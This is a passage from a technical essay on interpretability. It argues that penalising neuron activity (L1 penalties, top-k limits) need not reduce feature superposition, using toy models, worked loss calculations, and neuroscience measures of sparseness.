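# Why penalising neuron activity need not reduce feature superposition

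## Features, neurons and why rare features share space

Engineers can train a neural network so that only a few of its neurons are active on any one input. Whether an observer can then separately read each property that the network represents depends on how those properties are spread across the neurons and why they share neurons.

### Neurons, features and directions

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector for each token. Each layer takes this vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its output to it. In the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, a matrix turns the residual stream into a new vector, an activation function acts on each entry separately, and a second matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. A common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which sets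 negative numbers to zero.

A *neuron* is one coordinate of a layer whose activation function acts on each entry separately. Its value on an input is its activation, and the neuron fires when that value is not zero. A layer with m neurons produces an activation vector h with m entries. *Neuron sparsity* is how few of those entries are nonzero on a typical input.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French, or that the current token belongs to a legal citation. It has a value, which is zero when the property is absent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in the space of activations. If a layer represents d features with values x₁, …, x_d, its activation vector is approximately

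h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_d w_d.

The vector wᵢ is the *feature direction* of feature i, the pattern of activation that the feature adds when it is active. A direction such as (1, 0, 0) places the feature on a single neuron, while (0.6, 0.8, 0) spreads it over two. *Feature sparsity* is how rarely a feature is active across inputs, and p is the probability that it is active.

The axes of an MLP layer are special because the activation function acts on each one separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Rotation and ReLU do not commute, so adjusting the matrices on either side of the layer cannot compensate for rotating its coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with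 neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

The argument fails for the residual stream, which has no activation function of its own. One can rotate the whole stream, put the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it, and get an identical network. This works even with the normalisation step that many transformers apply before each layer. *ARO* (2026) explains that RMSNorm, which rescales a vector by its overall size, commutes with rotations, so one rotation shared by all the layers leaves the network's function unchanged. In practice, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes, special axes do emerge in trained residual streams, and it cites work that traces them to Adam, the standard training algorithm, whose updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Still, asking in advance whether a feature has a neuron to itself makes little sense for the residual stream, though it does make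 sense for the MLP layer.

*Superposition* concerns the directions of features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions on a set of features. First, each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other's, meaning that their inner product is not zero. Second, a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value from h, up to a stated tolerance. The paper measures recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. Without the recovery condition, any set of overlapping vectors would count as superposition, even if no later layer could extract anything from it.

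A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. When a layer represents more than m features, some of them must therefore overlap, and overlap has a price. Suppose that a later layer reads feature i by taking the inner product of h with wᵢ. It gets

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ xⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the signal. The sum is *interference*, the error that other active features cause when their directions overlap with wᵢ. An inactive feature contributes nothing to it.

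A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a *monosemantic* neuron responds to one. Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic when feature directions do not overlap.

### The toy model

No one has a complete list of the features in a real network. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a model small enough that they could choose the features themselves. Its input x is a list of d feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze this list into m numbers, with m smaller than d, and then reconstruct it:

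h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions, and the same directions serve for writing and for reading. The bias b shifts each output up or down before the ReLU. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs.

In one experiment, the model had 20 features of declining importance and five dimensions. When every feature was always active (p = 1), the model represented the five most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. As Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer, the model represented more of them, and the extra ones overlapped. Overlap began among the less important features and gradually reached the most important. The features first formed antipodal pairs, two features on opposite ends of one line, and then more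 elaborate arrangements. Without the final ReLU, the model represented only the top five features at every level of sparsity.

Rarity matters here because rare features are seldom active together. With 20 independent features at p = 0.1, about 61 per cent of inputs contain two or more active features. At p = 0.01 fewer than 2 per cent do, so the loss depends almost entirely on inputs with one active feature or none. When only one feature is active, negative interference adds no loss, because the ReLU sets the inactive features' negative readings to zero. A slightly negative bias can remove small positive interference as well, though it also shrinks the true signal a little.

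Strictly speaking, the hidden layer of this model has no neurons, because no activation function acts on h. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained versions with a ReLU on the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, common features got neurons of their own, and the neurons became polysemantic as the features grew rarer. A known weakness of this version is that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful for the task, and training produces weights that get around it. Elhage and colleagues then trained a model on a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. Again, each neuron represented one feature when features were common, and superposition appeared once they were rare enough. So a privileged basis did align features with neurons in these models, but only to an extent that depended on the statistics of the data.

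### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works out exactly what the hidden layer should store in the smallest case, where there are two features and the layer has one dimension. Each feature is either off (0) or on (1), independently of the other, and is on with probability p.

One option is a dedicated code, in which the layer stores only x₁, so h = x₁, and the decoder always outputs 0 for the second feature. The decoder reconstructs the first feature perfectly but makes a squared error of 1 whenever the second is on, so the expected error is p.

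The alternative is a shared code, with feature directions +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The decoder outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second, which is correct for three of the four possible inputs. If both features are off, h = 0 and both outputs are 0. If only the first is on, h = 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only the second is on, h = −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. If both are on, they cancel, so h = 0 and both outputs are 0 when they should be 1. This happens with probability p² and gives an error of 2, so the expected error is 2p².

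The shared code has the lower error when 2p² < p, that is, when p is below 1/2.

| p | Dedicated code: error p | Shared code: error 2p² | Shared error as a share of dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2% |

Dropping a feature causes an error every time the feature occurs, whereas making two features share space causes an error only when they occur together, which is much less frequent if they are rare and independent. If each feature occurs with probability p = 0.01, the shared code makes a mistake on one input in ten thousand. The ReLU decoder recovers 57 per cent of each feature's variance (R²) at p = 0.3, 89 per cent at p = 0.1 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01. A decoder without the ReLU never recovers more than 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

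Shi and colleagues point out that the dedicated code could do better by guessing the average value p for the missing feature instead of 0. This reduces its error from p to p(1 − p), so the break-even point with the shared code's error of 2p² moves down to p = 1/3. But a bias can also help the shared code. When h = 0, the features are either both off or both on, and the probability that they are both on is c = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). The best output for each feature at h = 0 is therefore c. For p below 1/2, the toy model can produce this output with directions of length √(1 − c) and a bias of c, and the error becomes 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²). At p = 0.3, that is 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the improved dedicated code. When both codes use their best bias, the shared code again has the lower error for all p below 1/2.

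The threshold for sharing depends on the features' relative importance. If errors on the first feature are weighted by I₁ and errors on the second by I₂, where I₁ > I₂, the plain dedicated code has an expected loss of I₂p and the plain shared code (I₁ + I₂)p². Sharing gives the lower loss only when p is below I₂/(I₁ + I₂). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, each must be active on fewer than one input in eleven for sharing to help.

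### How much of this is proved

Elhage and colleagues relied on training runs for larger models and calculated exact losses for a few hand-picked arrangements in small cases. In a comment published with their work, Tom McGrath exactly solved the model with two features, one dimension and no bias. He confirmed the general picture and found a solution they had not expected. When both features are common and important, the best weights can put them in nearly the same direction instead of opposite ones, so overlap alone does not show that features are rare.

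Several groups have since looked for theorems, and each has had to make simplifying assumptions. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Scherlis and colleagues for a model with a quadratic loss and centred, independent features. In this model, features can share dimensions at the optimum only if their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, exceeds 3, the value for a Gaussian. A feature that is ±1 with a small total probability p and otherwise zero has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it meets this condition when p is below 1/3. This threshold is close to the ones above, but it depends on the shape of the distribution rather than on rarity itself.

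Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove bounds on the loss of a model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, z^q, and has no bias and equally important features. With m dimensions and features that are each active with probability p, the best code using perpendicular directions reduces the loss by order pm. The best code using overlapping directions reduces it by order pm^q, provided that there are more than m^q features and p is below about m^(−q). With q = 3 and ten dimensions, the reduction from overlapping directions is roughly a hundred times larger, ignoring constants, for features active on fewer than one input in a thousand. For more common features, the gap between the upper and lower bounds grows, and the size of the advantage remains open.

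Analysis of the ReLU model itself has so far relied more on approximation than on proof. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) treats the overlaps among a large number of equally important features as random noise and checks the resulting predictions against trained models. Leaving a feature out adds a loss proportional to p. Representing it, when the model also represents all the others, adds a loss proportional to p²(d/m) log(1/p). This is the comparison between p and p² from the two-feature example, with an extra factor for crowding. The two losses are equal at a width of about E log(d/E), where E = pd is the average number of active features. With 10,000 features, of which 50 are active at a time, that width is roughly 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Wider models represented every feature and narrower ones dropped some, but at every width tested, the models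 represented more features than they had dimensions.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about ReLU(WᵀWx + b) for features that are on or off at random. If the directions overlap only slightly and cover the space evenly, a suitable bias lets the model identify exactly which features are on, with high probability, as long as the average number of active features stays below the order of m/log d. This establishes that good shared codes exist but not that training finds them, and none of these results shows that it does for the ReLU model at scale.

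Too little training can make rare features seem to share dimensions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports this in a rerun of the toy model, where nothing forced the features to share. A rare feature appears in few batches, so the model learns it slowly. After 8,000 training steps instead of 1,500, every feature had its own dimension.

Nearly all of this work assumes that features occur independently, but in real text they do not. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together ended up with directions that reinforce each other, so the presence of "December" helps the model reconstruct "Christmas". This interference is useful and does not come from rarity. The independent case explains why rare features can share space with little error, but it does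 not account for every overlap in a trained language model.

### Penalties on neurons and penalties on learned features

There are two standard ways to make a network's neurons fire less. An *L1 activation penalty* adds a term to the training loss that is proportional to the total size of the activations:

L = L_task + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_m|), averaged over inputs.

L_task is the loss the network would have anyway, such as its error in predicting the next token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Elhage and colleagues wrote that such a term removes superposition from their toy models, at the price of a higher loss. A *top-k limit* changes the layer instead of the loss. It keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

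TopK(h)ⱼ = hⱼ if hⱼ is among the k largest entries of h, and 0 otherwise.

For the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.4), the L1 sum is 1.4, and a top-2 limit leaves (0.9, 0, 0, 0.4). A vector's *L0* is the number of nonzero entries it has. The top-k limit caps the L0 of the neurons at k on every input, while the L1 penalty only discourages high total activation. Neither formula contains x, W or any other reference to features.

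A very similar penalty appears in the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual tool for *dictionary learning*, which means estimating feature directions from recorded activations by writing each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, recorded activation vectors h from small language models and trained a separate network with one hidden layer to reconstruct them. The SAE computes coefficients c = ReLU(Mh + b) and the reconstruction ĥ = Mᵀc. Each row of M is one learned direction, and there can be more rows than h has entries. Its loss is

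‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖c‖₁,

the reconstruction error plus α times the sum of the coefficients. Cunningham and colleagues held the rows of M at a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller. The L1 term here acts on c, the coefficients of the learned features, and so it favours explanations of h that use few features at a time. The penalty on neurons acts on h itself, while the network is still learning what to put there. Raising α gives a sparser description of a network that stays as it was, whereas raising λ trains a different network.

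## Sparse firing and sparse features are different quantities

An L1 penalty or a top-k limit acts on the number of neurons that fire on an input. This is different from how often each feature occurs and from how many features share the layer. One inequality relates these three quantities, and it allows a network to reduce firing in more than one way.

### A bound on the number of active neurons

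Suppose that a layer has m neurons and represents d features, that each feature is active with probability p, and that each feature direction has s nonzero entries. Each feature then uses s neurons. Suppose also that the whole layer is silent when no feature is active. A neuron can fire only if at least one active feature uses it, so the number of active neurons on any input is at most s times the number of active features. On average dp features are active, and therefore

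expected number of active neurons ≤ d·p·s.

This holds even if the features are not independent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. If features differ in frequency and spread, the right-hand side becomes the sum of pᵢsᵢ over all features.

The bound can overestimate how often a neuron fires because it counts an input twice when two of the neuron's features are active, and those features may also cancel each other. In the earlier example with two features in one dimension, p = 0.1 gives a bound of 20 per cent, but under the shared code h is nonzero on only 18 per cent of inputs, because the features cancel when both are on. For rare features the difference is small. A neuron that serves 99 independent features, none of which cancel, fires on 9.4 per cent of inputs when p = 0.001, and the bound is 9.9 per cent.

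Now take a layer of 1,000 neurons with 5,000 features, each active on one input in a thousand, so that five are active on an average input. If every feature uses 200 neurons, the bound is 1,000, the entire layer. A penalty could bring it down to 50 in two ways:

- The network keeps all 5,000 features and uses 10 neurons for each instead of 200. The number of features per neuron, d/m, stays at 5.
- The network keeps 200 neurons per feature and drops all but 250 features. Then d/m falls to 0.25.

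Both networks satisfy the penalty equally well by this measure, but only dropping features necessarily reduces d/m. In Elhage and colleagues' reading, an L1 penalty removes superposition from their toy models because it makes them drop features below a certain importance, especially those that do not line up with a neuron.

Using fewer neurons per feature reaches a limit at s = 1. If two features use the same single neuron, their directions are parallel, and a later layer could tell them apart only by the size of the activation, if at all. But a network can fire very sparsely without reaching s = 1.

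Dividing the inequality by m shows that the average share of neurons that fire is at most (d/m)·p·s. Rearranging this gives a minimum for d/m but no maximum, so a low firing rate is not by itself evidence that a layer holds few features.

### The pair code and the rotated code

If each pair of neurons in a 100-neuron layer represents one on/off feature, the layer represents 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 features. In this *pair code*, an active feature adds 1 to both of its neurons. When only one feature is active, 2 per cent of the neurons fire, but each neuron helps represent 99 features because it belongs to 99 pairs.

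With the directions scaled to unit length, the inner product of a feature's direction with itself is 1. With the direction of a feature that shares one neuron it is 1/2, and with any other it is 0. Each feature has 196 neighbours at 1/2 and 4,753 at 0. When only one feature is on, a threshold anywhere between 1/2 and 1 therefore picks it out exactly. The decoder of the toy model can do the same. Its output for the pair a and b is

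ReLU(h_a + h_b − 1).

This equals 1 if both neurons are on and 0 if one or neither is.

The code fails when features are active together. If the feature for neurons 1 and 2 and the feature for neurons 3 and 4 are both on, neurons 1 to 4 each have an activation of 1. The features for neurons 1 and 3 and for neurons 2 and 4 would produce the same vector, so no decoder can tell which two features are on. About 96 per cent of all combinations of two features are ambiguous in this way. The pair code therefore depends on features being very rare or excluding each other. If features occur independently, the ReLU decoder recovers about 98 per cent of each feature's variance when p is one in a million, and about 81 per cent when p is one in a hundred thousand. Such frequencies are plausible for language. Elhage and colleagues guess that people with a modest public presence, themselves included, come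 up in fewer than one token in a million.

In the opposite case, the layer represents only 100 features, whose directions are perpendicular and have entries of 0.1 or −0.1. The rows of a 100 × 100 Hadamard matrix, divided by 10, give such directions. In this *rotated code*, one active feature fires every neuron in the layer, and every neuron responds to every feature. Yet the inner product of h with a feature's direction equals that feature's value exactly, however many others are active, so there is no interference and no superposition. Shi and colleagues make the same point with two features and two neurons. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, and rotating back restores the original code.

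ReLU activations are never negative, and two directions with only positive entries cannot be perpendicular. The rotated code therefore needs either an activation function that allows both signs or a constant offset that keeps every neuron positive. With the offset, the neurons fire even when all the features are off, so the bound above no longer applies, but the features still add perpendicular changes to h.

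The two codes also differ in total overlap, the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all the other features. For d unit-length directions in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a classical lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the total across all features. With 4,950 features in 100 dimensions, the bound averages 48.5 per feature. The pair code has 196 × 1/4 = 49, almost the minimum, while random directions that use all 100 neurons would have about 49.5.

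| Code on 100 neurons | Features | Neurons fired by one active feature | Features per neuron | Squared overlap per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pair code | 4,950 | 2 | 99 | 49 |
| Rotated code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Random directions | 4,950 | 100 | 4,950 | about 49.5 |

The lower bound depends on d and m but not on s. If a network moved from random directions to the pair code, the number of neurons that one feature fires would fall from 100 to 2, but the total overlap would stay almost unchanged.

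Neuroscientists have long observed that a code can represent many more items if slightly more of its neurons fire. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, distinguish local codes, in which each neuron helps represent at most one item, from sparse codes, in which each item activates a small set of neurons and the sets may overlap. A local code on N neurons can represent at most N items, and capacity then grows roughly exponentially with the share of active neurons, as long as that share is small. For example, using triples instead of pairs of neurons raises the number of possible combinations on 100 neurons from 4,950 to 161,700, while the share that fires rises from 2 to 3 per cent. Foldiak and Endres also distinguish the code for a whole scene from the codes for the objects in it. Each object may have a sparse code while the scene, which combines them, has a much denser one. In the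 bound above, s applies to a single object and dp·s to the scene.

### Population sparseness and lifetime sparseness

Neuroscientists ran into a related ambiguity when they tried to measure whether the brain uses a sparse code. *Population sparseness* describes how few neurons respond to a given stimulus, and *lifetime sparseness* describes how few stimuli a given neuron responds to. In a table with a row for each stimulus, a column for each neuron, and a 1 wherever the neuron fires, population sparseness describes how few 1s are in a row, and lifetime sparseness how few are in a column.

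Foldiak and Endres point out that, for neurons that are simply on or off, the average share of stimuli that activate a neuron equals the average share of neurons that a stimulus activates. Both equal the share of 1s in the table of neurons and stimuli. The distributions around that average can still be very different. If 100 neurons all fire together on 2 per cent of stimuli and are otherwise silent, each neuron is highly selective, but any stimulus that gets a response activates the entire population. If the same two neurons fire on every stimulus and the other 98 never fire, the population response is always sparse, but neither of the two active neurons discriminates between stimuli.

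Early measurements worked column by column, because experimenters usually recorded one neuron at a time. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, showed macaques 23 faces and 45 other images and computed, for each neuron,

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²),

where r is the neuron's firing rate and the means run over the stimuli. For a neuron that is either silent or fires at one fixed rate, a is the fraction of stimuli it fires for, so a low value means a sparse response. The average was 0.65, or 0.33 after Rolls and Tovee subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing. They had chosen these neurons because their best response to a face was more than twice their best response to anything else. So a neuron can have a clear preference for one category and still respond to a large share of the stimuli.

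Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, rescaled this measure so that 0 per cent means an equal response to every movie frame and 100 per cent means a response to only one. Across 61 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques, it rose from 41 to 62 per cent when the movies extended well beyond the small patch of the visual field that drives each neuron directly. Because this measure describes individual neurons, they used a separate statistic for the population, the kurtosis of the responses pooled over all neurons and frames, which also rose, from 4.1 to 10.2.

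Once researchers could record many neurons together, they could also apply the formula to rows, averaging over neurons for each stimulus. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), note that the two averages agree if the neurons are statistically independent, but differ in practice because neurons depend on one another. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) found such a difference in monkey inferotemporal cortex, where an earlier study with a smaller sample had concluded that the two averages were identical.

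Neither measure counts how many features a neuron responds to. *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) defines a "sparse distributed" code as one in which all cells respond equally often across images but each has a low probability of responding to any single image. The pair code fits this definition if exactly one feature is on at a time and all features are equally common. Every stimulus then fires 2 per cent of the neurons, and every neuron fires on 2 per cent of the stimuli. The code is sparse by both measures, but the stimuli that fire any one neuron still belong to 99 different features.

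Changes in firing sparseness during learning are no better a guide to the features. Berkes and colleagues recorded from 15 ferrets between eye opening and adulthood and found that both kinds of sparseness fell with age, which they took as evidence that the visual cortex does not optimise for sparse firing. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) replied in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes for Natural Images* with simulations of a network designed to learn a sparse code. Firing became less sparse during training when the neurons started with high firing thresholds and strong mutual inhibition, and sparser when they started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. Both versions ended with similar levels of sparseness and learned the localised edge detectors typical of the visual cortex.

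### Two tempting arguments

One common line of reasoning about activity penalties is that they remove superposition:

1. Superposition makes neurons respond to several features.
2. Sparse firing makes each neuron respond to only one.
3. A penalty that makes firing sparse therefore removes superposition.

When there are more features than neurons (d > m), at least one neuron must respond to two or more features. If each neuron responded to only one feature, no two feature directions would share a neuron, so all of them would be perpendicular and there would be no superposition. But sparse firing does not limit a neuron to one feature, as the pair code shows. A neuron that responds to r features, each present in a fraction p of inputs, fires on at most a fraction rp of inputs, so limiting how often it fires limits only the product of r and p. If p is one in a million, a neuron can respond to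 99 features and still fire on only about one input in ten thousand.

The argument also fails in a more cautious form, which claims only that sparser firing reduces mixing and that less mixing means less superposition. Going from the random directions to the pair code cuts the number of features per neuron from 4,950 to 99, a fiftyfold reduction in mixing, but the layer still holds 49.5 features per dimension.

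Elhage and colleagues describe a setting in which something close to this argument would work. They imagine a network that can have any number of neurons and spends computation only on those that fire. Such a network could replace a neuron that serves 99 features with 99 dedicated neurons without using more computation, so superposition would lose most of its benefit. In their account, features are sparser than the neurons that carry them, and superposition makes use of this difference. For the same reason, they expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input. An L1 penalty or a top-k limit on a layer of fixed width penalises or restricts firing, but it does not add the neurons needed to give each feature its own.

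The opposite conclusion can seem to follow from the toy models themselves:

1. Sparser features lead to more superposition.
2. An activity penalty increases sparsity.
3. An activity penalty therefore leads to more superposition.

Both premises are true in some sense, but "sparsity" means something different in each. In the toy-model result it refers to p, the probability that a feature is present in an input, while in the statement about the penalty it refers to the number of neurons that fire. Elhage and colleagues set p when they generated the data, before the network had any activations to penalise. Similarly, if 2 per cent of a text collection is in French, the feature "in French" has p = 0.02 whatever the penalty strength λ.

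Elhage and colleagues compared networks that computed absolute values using different amounts of superposition. They warned that the losses were not comparable, because making the features sparser had changed the task. An activity penalty keeps the data and the original task the same and adds a term to the loss. To support the second argument, an experiment would have to hold p fixed and raise λ. In the toy models, an L1 penalty had the opposite effect to the one this argument predicts.

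In the two-feature example at p = 0.1, the dedicated code makes h nonzero on 10 per cent of inputs and the shared code on 18 per cent. The code with superposition has denser activity, even though the features are equally sparse in both cases.

### When a penalty could make features rarer

An argument close to the second one is valid. In the toy model the features are inputs, so training cannot change which ones exist. A layer inside a language model computes its features from earlier layers, and training determines which ones it computes. The data fixes how often any given property occurs, but a penalty could lead the network to compute different properties, which might be rarer.

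Suppose that every text in a collection is in one of ten languages and on one of ten subjects, with all combinations equally common. A layer could represent languages and subjects separately, using 20 features, each with p = 0.1, two of which are active on every input. Or it could represent each combination, such as a French text about law, as one feature. It would then have 100 features, each with p = 0.01, and one would be active on every input. If each feature uses s neurons in either case, the bound on active neurons falls from 2s to s. Both codes identify the language and the subject, but with the second, a later layer that uses only the language must combine ten features to get it.

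Here the penalty creates an incentive to represent more numerous and more specific features. A layer with 20 neurons could give each broad feature its own neuron, but not each of the 100 combinations. If it represented all the combinations, their directions would have to overlap, but the overlap would cause little harm because only one combination is active at a time. The toy models produce superposition under these conditions.

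Replacing broad features with narrow ones does not always lower the bound. If a network splits one feature with p = 0.1 into ten mutually exclusive features with p = 0.01 each, the average number of active features stays the same, and so does the bound. The reduction in the example came from using one feature where two had been active together.

Whether such a change increases superposition also depends on which features the network still represents. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a feature: the network does not learn it, stores it in superposition, or gives it a dimension of its own. A rarer feature usually contributes less to the loss, so a network under a strong penalty may drop it. Supporting the argument therefore requires evidence that the penalised network computes rarer features and that it still represents enough of them for their directions to overlap. Firing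 rates cannot show that the features are rarer, because a neuron in the pair code fires up to 99 times as often as any one of its features.

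## What an L1 penalty charges for and what a top-k limit allows

Elhage and colleagues say it is "quite easy" to get rid of superposition in their toy models by adding the L1 penalty λ‖h‖₁. If this holds in general, the difference between sparse firing and sparse features matters much less in practice than the pair code suggests.

### The evidence for the claim

Elhage and colleagues make the claim in a few sentences of a discussion of research strategy. They give no plot, value of λ, count of surviving features or figure for the increase in loss. They also do not say whether they used the plain toy model, in which the entries of h can be negative, or a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer. They add that extending the method to real networks "isn't trivial", but they expect that someone can do it.

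Several outside researchers posted replications alongside the paper. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the basic demonstrations, the diagrams showing when features start to share a dimension, and one of the geometry plots. Marius Hobbhahn reproduced the basic results and the whole section on models with neurons. None of the comments mentions the L1 result.

The closest experiment to a rerun is in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, by Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022). They generated 512 features, each active on one input in 64, and projected them into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons was then trained to recover the original features. To measure how monosemantic each neuron was, they activated one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of all its responses.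 They counted a neuron as monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999.

Jermyn and colleagues tried several strengths of L1 penalty on the neurons' activations. Too strong a penalty hurt performance on the task, and too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic. The best strength in between gave a highly monosemantic network, about as good as one they had trained without a penalty by starting all the biases at a negative value. So the penalty can do roughly what Elhage and colleagues expected. But this layer had two neurons for every feature, so it could give each feature its own neuron without dropping any. The experiment does not show what happens when features outnumber neurons, where superposition is hard to avoid.

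The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* tests a different penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, on the original toy model with two features and one dimension. As λ grew, the model stopped representing both features in that dimension and represented either one or neither. This doesn't necessarily support the L1 claim, because a penalty on weights treats rare features very differently from a penalty on activations.

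### Which features an L1 penalty removes

Elhage and colleagues do not derive the importance threshold below which they expect the penalty to remove features, but a short calculation gives it. Suppose that a feature has an axis of the hidden layer to itself, and that its direction has length a. When the feature has the value x, its neuron has the activation ax. The toy model uses the same weights for writing and reading, so the output is a²x. The feature is active with probability p and then falls at random between 0 and 1, so the average of x is p/2 and the average of x² is p/3. If the feature has importance I, its expected contribution to the total loss is

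I·(p/3)·(1 − a²)² + λ·(p/2)·a.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty. Dropping the feature (a = 0) costs I·p/3. Keeping it at full length (a = 1) costs λ·p/2. Keeping it is therefore cheaper when

I > 1.5λ.

The probability p cancels because a feature's contributions to the reconstruction loss and to the penalty both shrink in proportion to p. A feature that occurs once in a million inputs therefore needs the same importance I to be kept as one that occurs once in ten. Since I is the weight of an error on an input where the feature occurs, the penalty removes features that matter little each time they occur, whatever their frequency.

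The network can slightly lower the threshold for keeping a feature by shortening the feature's direction. A feature is worth keeping at length a if I > 1.5λ/(2a − a³). The denominator is largest at a ≈ 0.82, where it is about 1.09, so the threshold falls from 1.5λ at length 1 to about 1.38λ. The network's outputs for the features it keeps are too small. With I = 2λ, the best length is about 0.89, and the output is 79 per cent of the true value.

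Training can also eliminate features that clear the threshold. When a is close to zero, the benefit of lengthening the direction grows with a², while the penalty grows with a, so a direction that starts out short enough shrinks to zero. For I = 2λ, this happens when the starting length is below about 0.19, and even for I = 10λ, when it is below about 0.04.

The toy model's output bias lets it output a dropped feature's average value instead of 0, which reduces the error from dropping the feature. This raises the threshold for keeping a feature at full length to 6λ/(4 − 3p). The threshold is still close to 1.5λ for rare features, but it is 1.62λ at p = 0.1 and 6λ for a feature that is always active. If anything, the penalty makes common features harder to keep than rare ones.

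Unlike an L1 penalty on activations, a penalty on squared weights does not depend on how often a feature occurs. A direction of length 1 always adds λ to the loss, while representing its feature still reduces the loss by I·p/3. The model therefore keeps the direction only if I > 3λ/p, or I > 300λ when p = 0.01. This agrees with *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, where the model represented neither feature when λ was large and the features were rare. Because the two penalties differ in this way, that result does not show how an L1 penalty on activations would affect superposition.

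As Guo and colleagues note, dropping some features does not remove superposition if those that remain still outnumber the dimensions.

The experiment with 20 features and five dimensions shows how strong the penalty would have to be. Elhage and colleagues made each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before, so the importances are 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.34, 0.24, 0.17 and so on. If the features are rare enough for interference to be negligible, λ = 0.05 puts the threshold at about 0.07, and the model keeps eight features in five dimensions. With λ = 0.13 the threshold is about 0.18, and the model keeps five features, so each can have its own dimension. But it then recovers the most important feature at 95 per cent of its true value and the fifth at 77 per cent. A penalty of this strength would produce the results Elhage and colleagues describe, including the higher loss.

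The declining importances matter here, because they let the penalty remove some features and spare others. Suppose instead that two features are equally important (I = 1) and share one dimension, as in the plain toy model without a bias. The model can represent neither, represent one, or place them at opposite ends of the axis. With p = 0.1 and directions of length 1, the total expected costs are:

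| λ | Neither feature | One feature | Both, at opposite ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| 0.7 | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.069 |

At low λ, the shared code gives the lowest total loss. From about λ = 0.68, dropping both features gives a lower loss, but this removes superposition here only because the layer no longer represents anything. Keeping just one feature is not best at any λ, so the penalty never turns the shared code into a dedicated one.

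### Spread and overlap

The table shows that the L1 penalty is no lower when each feature has its own axis. When only one of two features is active, it contributes as much to ‖h‖₁ whether they sit at opposite ends of one axis or on separate axes. When both are active, they partly cancel on the shared axis, so the penalty there is slightly lower on average. If each feature is independently active with probability p, and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when active, the average ‖h‖₁ is p − 2p²/3 on the shared axis and p on two dedicated ones.

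Each axis shared in this way can hold two features. In the example with λ = 0.05, the eight surviving features could fit on five axes, three of them shared. The L1 term would not penalise the sharing.

A layer that ends in a ReLU cannot do this, because its activations are never negative. If the feature directions have no negative entries either, the penalty takes an especially simple form:

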